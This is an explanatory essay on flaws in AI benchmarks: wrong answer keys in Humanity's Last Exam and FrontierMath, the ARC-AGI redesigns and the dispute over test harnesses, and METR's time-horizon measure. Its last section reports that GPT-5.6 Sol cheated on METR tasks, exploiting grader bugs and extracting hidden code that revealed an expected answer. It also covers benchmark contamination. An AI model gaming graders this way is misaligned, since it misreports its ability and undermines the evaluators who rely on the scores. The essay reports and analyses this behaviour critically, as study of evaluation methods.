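Phan and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. Before releasing HLE, they had expert reviewers examine 200 questions, removed or rewrote others with similar faults, and then had a new sample of 200 examined. They estimate from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. By Miller's formula, the margin of error for that estimate, with a sample of 200, is about 5 points either way. After FutureHouse's audit, they ran another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%.

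The difference between 18% and 29% probably depends largely on who makes the final decision about an answer. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's author reply to objections. They say that one reviewer sometimes found a decades-old paper confirming the official answer that the others had missed. When they counted every question on which at least one expert dissented, their figure rose from 18% to 25%.

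They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them, and that some multiple-choice questions only ask for the most plausible option. These are good reasons not to treat every objection as proof of an error. But they also make the keys harder to trust, because the submission rules asked for unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. An outsider can't easily check an answer that rests on an unpublished experiment, and the contributor has an interest in defending it.

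The makers of HLE ran a public bug bounty after its release and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will update regularly.

### HLE-Verified

The most extensive repair came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company whose Qwen models are among those tested on HLE. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted all 2,500 questions in two stages.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation. Several AI models also attempted the question eight times, so that the team could compare their answers with the key. The team's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the team's experts chose between the repairs or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The team labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain" because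 settling them would take expertise or evidence it didn't have.

One revised question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a draft model propose the next word and a target model accept or reject it. The question asks how often the target accepts when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 1, because the algorithm accepts a word with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), which is exactly 1 when the models are the same. The original answer is arguably right about real hardware, but it's wrong about the algorithm.

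In many of the 1,143 revised questions, only the explanation was faulty, which does not affect a model's score. The table shows some models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only the questions where the team changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
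| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most of the models, the gain over all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the team changed the problem or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. That share is in the same range as the earlier audits found, although it includes repairs to notation and wording. The repairs raised scores but did not change the ranking of the seven models in the paper's results.

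Models also did better on the changed questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2's overall score of 43.3% implies that it got about 40% of the unchanged questions right, compared with 52.5% of the changed ones. The original filter would produce this pattern, because a sound question got into HLE only if models failed it, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Models could then get that question right once its key was corrected. A more worrying possibility is that the team, which used models' answers as evidence, changed some keys to match mistakes that models share. The unchanged questions may also still include wrong keys, which would lower the scores there.

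### FrontierMath's corrected version

Epoch AI initially had a second set of reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems. They found errors in about 1 in 20, which Epoch AI compared to the error rates of other major benchmarks. It said it was expanding expert review and its rewards for people who report errors.

That estimate was much too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed them. It released the corrected version, v2, on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

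| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI thus corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Since the May review put the share of problems with fatal errors at about a third, some of the 147 presumably had smaller faults.

If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been impossible to pass, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original 50. The highest score Epoch AI is known to have recorded on the original set was lower. In *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Google reports that its system of that name solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%. If those 23 were all sound, the system solved between 74% and 79% of the sound private problems, depending on how many of the two public problems were faulty.

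### From 31% to 88% in five months

The best score on Tier 4 rose from 31% in January 2026 to 88% in June, but Epoch AI corrected the test's problems between those months. The Decoder reported the January score in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and the June score in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Date | System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
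|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (previous record) | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |

Two of the 43 problems in the corrected set are public and don't count towards the score, so 88% means 36 out of 41.

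Scores on the original and corrected sets are not directly comparable. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 original private problems, or 31%. If those 15 problems were all sound, the same solutions would score 37% on the corrected set of 41. If it could also solve all 12 corrected problems, it would have 27 out of 41, or 66%, more than double its original score without any change to the model.

The harnesses differed too. Epoch AI normally stops a model after a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and limits each Python calculation to 30 seconds. Its staff entered the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical trouble. They also entered the problems for Google's system and collected its answers, without the developers seeing either, but that system used its own tools and had no limit on computation.

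On the most generous estimate, correcting the problems could account for more than half of the rise from 31% to 88%, but not all of it, because 66% is still 22 points below Claude Fable 5's score.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

Some people were suspicious of FrontierMath scores because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 25% on problems where earlier models had managed only 2%. Its funding of the benchmark became public afterwards, as did its access to most of the problems and solutions. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* criticizes the lack of transparency and says that Epoch AI paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 for their problems.

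Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that building a test of this size takes substantial resources and that it had approached several possible funders. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. *Thinking Machines* adds that, according to both organisations, a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems.

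Outsiders can't verify that OpenAI kept this agreement, and a ban on training would not stop the company from using the problems to choose between versions of a model. The held-out set helps, because a model that had benefited from access should do worse on it. But 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. For a model that scores around 25%, the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out and 250 visible problems has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

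Epoch AI could also test for a leak by checking how often o3's answers matched the wrong keys that Epoch has since corrected. A capable model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong answer to a research problem unless it has seen the key. A high match rate would therefore be strong evidence of a leak, though a low rate would not rule one out.

Later scores make the dispute less important for judging what AI systems can do. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on the corrected Tier 4, although only OpenAI had privileged access to part of the benchmark. A system can evidently score well without such access, but this result doesn't show whether the access helped o3.

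### Who can check the key

Any teacher of the subject can check most answers in a school exam, but a Tier 4 problem may take a specialist several days, and few specialists may work in that branch of mathematics. A reviewer who doesn't solve the problem independently has to follow the author's solution and can easily accept its mistakes. That may be why FrontierMath's second reviewers found so few errors.

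In the sciences and humanities, reviewers can't always tell whether an answer is right, even with more time. Among the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at once, they could classify most mathematical answers as right or wrong, and judged 37% of them wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain.

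Models have become useful for finding wrong answer keys because they can now solve many of the problems. When a model fails most sound questions, its disagreement with the key is very weak evidence that the key is wrong. By the formula above, if 5% of keys are wrong and the model solves 95% of the sound questions, about half of its apparent failures come from wrong keys, and a person only has to review a short list. The evidence is stronger when several models independently agree on an answer that differs from the key, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

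A model's confidence may also help to identify wrong answer keys. Zhai and colleagues asked models how sure they were of each answer and measured the calibration error, which is the gap between their confidence and their success. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, which suggests that it had often been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong under the old key. But confidence alone is a poor guide. When Phan and colleagues first tested models on HLE, the models were confident about nearly everything and usually wrong, with calibration errors from 73 to 89.

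Reviewing only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key misses any mistakes the two share. People also have to make the final decision about each flagged question, or the corrected test will partly measure agreement with the models that helped correct it.

Epoch AI's newest mathematics test needs no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. People still have to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly, or a system could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

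## ARC-AGI: a test redesigned twice as scores rose

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are hard because they require specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without such knowledge, but for years AI systems mostly could not. As scores rose, its makers released a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

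In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. He used chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program, however, may owe its skill to what its programmers knew or to millions of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a program can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task.

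Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and limited experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He made 1,000 puzzles to measure this and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A simplified version of one puzzle goes like this:

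1. In the first pair, the input has a red square in column 2 and a blue square in column 7 of the same row. In the output, the red square is in column 6 and the blue one hasn't moved.
2. The rule could be "move red four cells to the right" or "move red towards blue until they touch".
3. In the second pair, red starts several cells above blue and ends directly on top of it. Only the rule about touching fits both pairs.
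4. In the test grid, red starts to the right of blue. The solver has to draw the whole output grid, with red against blue's right side, and passes only if every cell is correct.

The puzzles require only basic notions that people have without schooling, such as objects, contact, small numbers and symmetry.

Chollet listed several weaknesses himself. The puzzles might resemble each other enough to allow shortcuts, and nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted success at anything else. He also thought a better test would let the solver interact with a task and would measure how much feedback it needed.

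### Version 1: program search and o3

The first successful method was brute-force program search. A programmer who writes 100 simple operations, such as "rotate", "crop" and "recolour", can combine them into a million three-step programs. A computer tries them all on the example pairs, keeps those that produce the right outputs and applies one to the test grid.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles by search. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49%, mostly by the same method. Nearly half of the test may therefore have rewarded computing power more than abstract reasoning.

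They describe two other problems. Four competitions used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores in total. An entrant could learn a little about the hidden puzzles from each score by changing a program and seeing whether it did better. The second problem was that the human baseline came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private test.

Language models did worse than program search. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark. In December 2024, it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 100 puzzles kept for testing companies' models:

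| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 |

The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles at an extra cost of roughly $38,000 for each additional one, whereas a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

These costs are estimates, because the preview had no public price. Chollet and colleagues estimated the same two runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle, compared with about $27 and $4,560 in the table. The higher figures seem to use the price of o1-pro, an earlier OpenAI model, while ARC Prize now uses the lower price of o3-pro. The amount of computation is the same in both estimates, so the dollar figures depend partly on OpenAI's prices.

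ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. It noted that OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had tested a version not trained on them. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model and scored 53% at medium effort.

By 2026, the best models were close to the maximum score on the version 1 puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to them to examine whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can apply to closely related cases. The original grading can't show this because it checks only the finished grid.

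### Version 2: longer rules and more human testers

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles are harder to solve by searching through possible programs. In one of them, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each of the other shapes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes, match the numbers and recolour the shapes. Search quickly becomes impractical as rules get longer, because 100 operations can be combined into a million three-step programs but a trillion six-step ones.

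The redesign worked against search, and against everything else. The table shows scores from May 2025 in Chollet and colleagues' paper.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition (program search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Winner of the 2024 competition | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |

They treat scores below 5% as noise, so the order of these systems on version 2 means little.

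To check that the new puzzles were still easy enough for people, the designers paid 407 members of the public to try candidates in person. Every puzzle in the final test sets had been solved by at least two participants. The designers also matched the public and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. In version 1, the public puzzles were easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

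Testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and those who succeeded took a median of 2.2 minutes. ARC Prize's frequent claim that people can solve 100% of its tasks does not mean that a typical person scores 100%.

A model like o3 can raise its score by using more computation, so ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each score against its cost per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 a task, below the 85% needed for the grand prize.

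The best commercial models improved much faster. In July 2026, fourteen months after o3's 3.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains some of the progress on the first two versions. Keeping puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from training on millions of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how this could happen. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, few private puzzles are unfamiliar to the model. Chollet had warned in 2019 against tasks for which developers can generate unlimited practice material, and had hoped handmade puzzles would prevent this.

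The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends models the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning Gemini called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate training on ARC tasks, since the colour code is public and the model could have learned it from ordinary web text. It also doesn't show how much this familiarity affected Gemini's score.

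### Version 3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The format is close to the interactive test that Chollet proposed in 2019.

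The developers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything resembling an existing game. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. To guard against lucky wins, they required that a million random moves never beat a level after the first.

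Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 private ones are harder and use different mechanics, so that practising on the public games helps less. Half of the private games are for the annual competition. The other half, which ARC Prize calls semi-private, are for testing commercial models.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the human baseline is the number of moves taken by the middle performer among those who completed it. A model's score for the level is

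level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

Later levels have more weight. Here is a made-up game with five levels, in which the model finishes three:

| Level | Weight | Human moves | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
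| Total | 15 | | | | 2.25 |

The model's score for the game is 2.25/15, or 15%, even though it finished three levels out of five. Without the squaring it would be 23%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. It also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human baseline, but never more than 100% for a game. (The paper's text puts the limit for a level at 115%, while its formula squares 1.15 and gives 132%.)

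Most people would score well below 100%, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Only moves count towards the score, so a model can reason for an hour before making one without penalty, although the leaderboard shows the cost separately. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is only one kind of efficiency.

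### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. It describes three types of failure, in which the models identified what a key did but not the general rule, mistook a game for a different one from their training data, or passed a level without identifying why their actions had worked.

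In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then investigated its model's low score and found that the harness had partly caused it.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

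The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 was scored on the harder semi-private games.

ARC Prize had good reasons for a bare harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without special software and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers built their harness around a few public games, so a high score with it may measure their ingenuity more than the model's. Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they contain no strategies for playing the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded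 that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are published.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the 55 semi-private games, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

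| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

As of early October 2026, 62.7% appears to be the highest published score on the standard harness.

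### The model or the whole system

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row of the table, where Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

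TNW's headline goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra was much better at the games, and it also scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, but it may put a model that relies on private reasoning between moves at a disadvantage to one that writes good notes. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. It is also closer to the product that customers use. But evaluators can't read the reasoning it carries forward, so they know less about how the system reached its score.

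Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats a report that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, rather than the 99.9% on the published page. Both figures are in ARC Prize's table, at different levels of effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the best of six results. The choice makes little difference here because all six adapter scores lie within about three points, but it would matter a great deal on the standard harness.

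With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency in moves to keep distinguishing people from AI. The 99.9% run, however, cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A model that needs as few moves as a person hasn't necessarily learned in the same way. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about ARC-AGI-3 and argues that human-like efficiency should not define good reasoning. Astra's notes suggest it was working out the games more than trying moves at random. It wrote down the rules of each game and the positions of objects in its own shorthand, then planned several moves ahead.

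### Has the goal moved?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, wrote on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, as it had declined to call o3 AGI in 2024.

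People have complained about this kind of response since long before ARC. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a computer learned to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. The complaint has some merit in ARC-AGI's case, because Chollet made large claims for the test in 2019. He wrote that a system with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-level intelligence. When o3 came close to that level, ARC Prize said that passing was not proof of AGI and prepared a harder test. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". No result on the test can count in a model's favour if a low score shows that the model lacks general intelligence and a high score shows only that the test needs replacing.

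ARC Prize can reply that the tests have changed but the goal hasn't. In 2024, it said people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Each new version is an attempt to create such tasks. Version 2 succeeded, because ordinary people could solve puzzles on which o3 scored 3%. If a model had acquired a general ability to learn, its score would not have fallen so far when the puzzles changed but the format stayed the same.

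Chollet's original paper also supports the foundation. He called his claims about a future ARC solver "highly speculative" and said they might not hold if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts. He had proposed interactive tests years before any model did well, so version 3 wasn't invented to explain away o3's success.

This is a good defence of replacing the tests, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Nobody can prove that such tasks have become impossible to create, so no model can conclusively meet the criterion. Observers can, however, check how long each version lasts. Version 1 lasted five years before o3 came close to human scores. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on version 2 after sixteen months, and Astra, with the adapter, reached 99.9% on version 3 after about six. It seems to be getting harder to create tasks of this kind that models fail for long, although some of the speed may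 come from developers practising on similar tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Results for Astra give this some support. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general performance, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its huge lead on ARC-AGI-3. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, and an index that rewards knowledge may not register better learning. But Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test, and comparisons like this one can help to answer that question.

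The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported in July 2026 that work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. Most people can't do either in a 90-minute session. If the next version drops the requirement that ordinary people can pass, a model's failure will no longer be evidence of the gap between people and AI that the first three versions set out to measure.

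## METR's agent tasks: models that game the grader and outgrow the tasks

METR, the nonprofit that asked maintainers to review SWE-bench patches, is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

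A time horizon, unlike a percentage, has no fixed maximum, but METR needs long enough tasks to measure it. In 2026, the best models outgrew METR's longest tasks, and one cheated so often that METR could not settle on a score for it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If a task has no successful attempts, a researcher estimates its length.

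An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions. In a slightly simpler form, it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, for any value of β.

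Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 4 hours and β = 1. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and an 80% time horizon of 1 hour. With a flatter curve (β = 0.6), the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

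Some of the tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. People often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) lists first in a note on the measure's limitations. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the person being timed is best thought of as a new hire or freelancer, since the human testers have never seen the project before. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

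A model can also succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### New tasks and a corrected curve

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the grader was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

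The new suite changed the scores of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimated horizons fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so progress now looked faster. METR's estimate of the best horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. It also switched to new software for running the agents, but that accounts for little of the change.

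In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The old method included a penalty that favoured flatter curves. A strong model can easily do most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

After the correction, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, stood at 12 hours. METR then tried other reasonable ways of calculating it. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them are probably genuine.

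In another experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve's formula gives failure on very easy tasks a very low probability, so even a few such failures force a much flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

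The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

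To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. If the model passes nearly everything, its horizon is long, but the estimate of its length depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" a month after its release.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The interval extends well past the longest tasks in the suite, none of which takes more than 30 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

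The suite had been short of tasks at the most important lengths before. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. The post also argues that a horizon may add little information beyond the percentage of tasks passed.

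### GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three horizons

A month after the notice, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task within its rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

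METR calculated the horizon under three rules for these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It cheats in five attempts, and in the other five it succeeds once and fails four times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 20% if METR discards the cheating attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success.

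METR normally counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the model would have failed those attempts if it had worked honestly. This can underestimate the model's ability, because it may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved, since cheating was easier. If the reviewers caught all the cheating, the rule gives the lowest possible success rate for each task.

Discarding the attempts assumes that they would have turned out like the honest ones, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the result. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

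If cheating counts as success, a model gets the same credit for finding a flaw in the grader as for doing the task. Finding the flaw may take skill, but it doesn't help a customer who needs working software. A horizon of 270 hours is also nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

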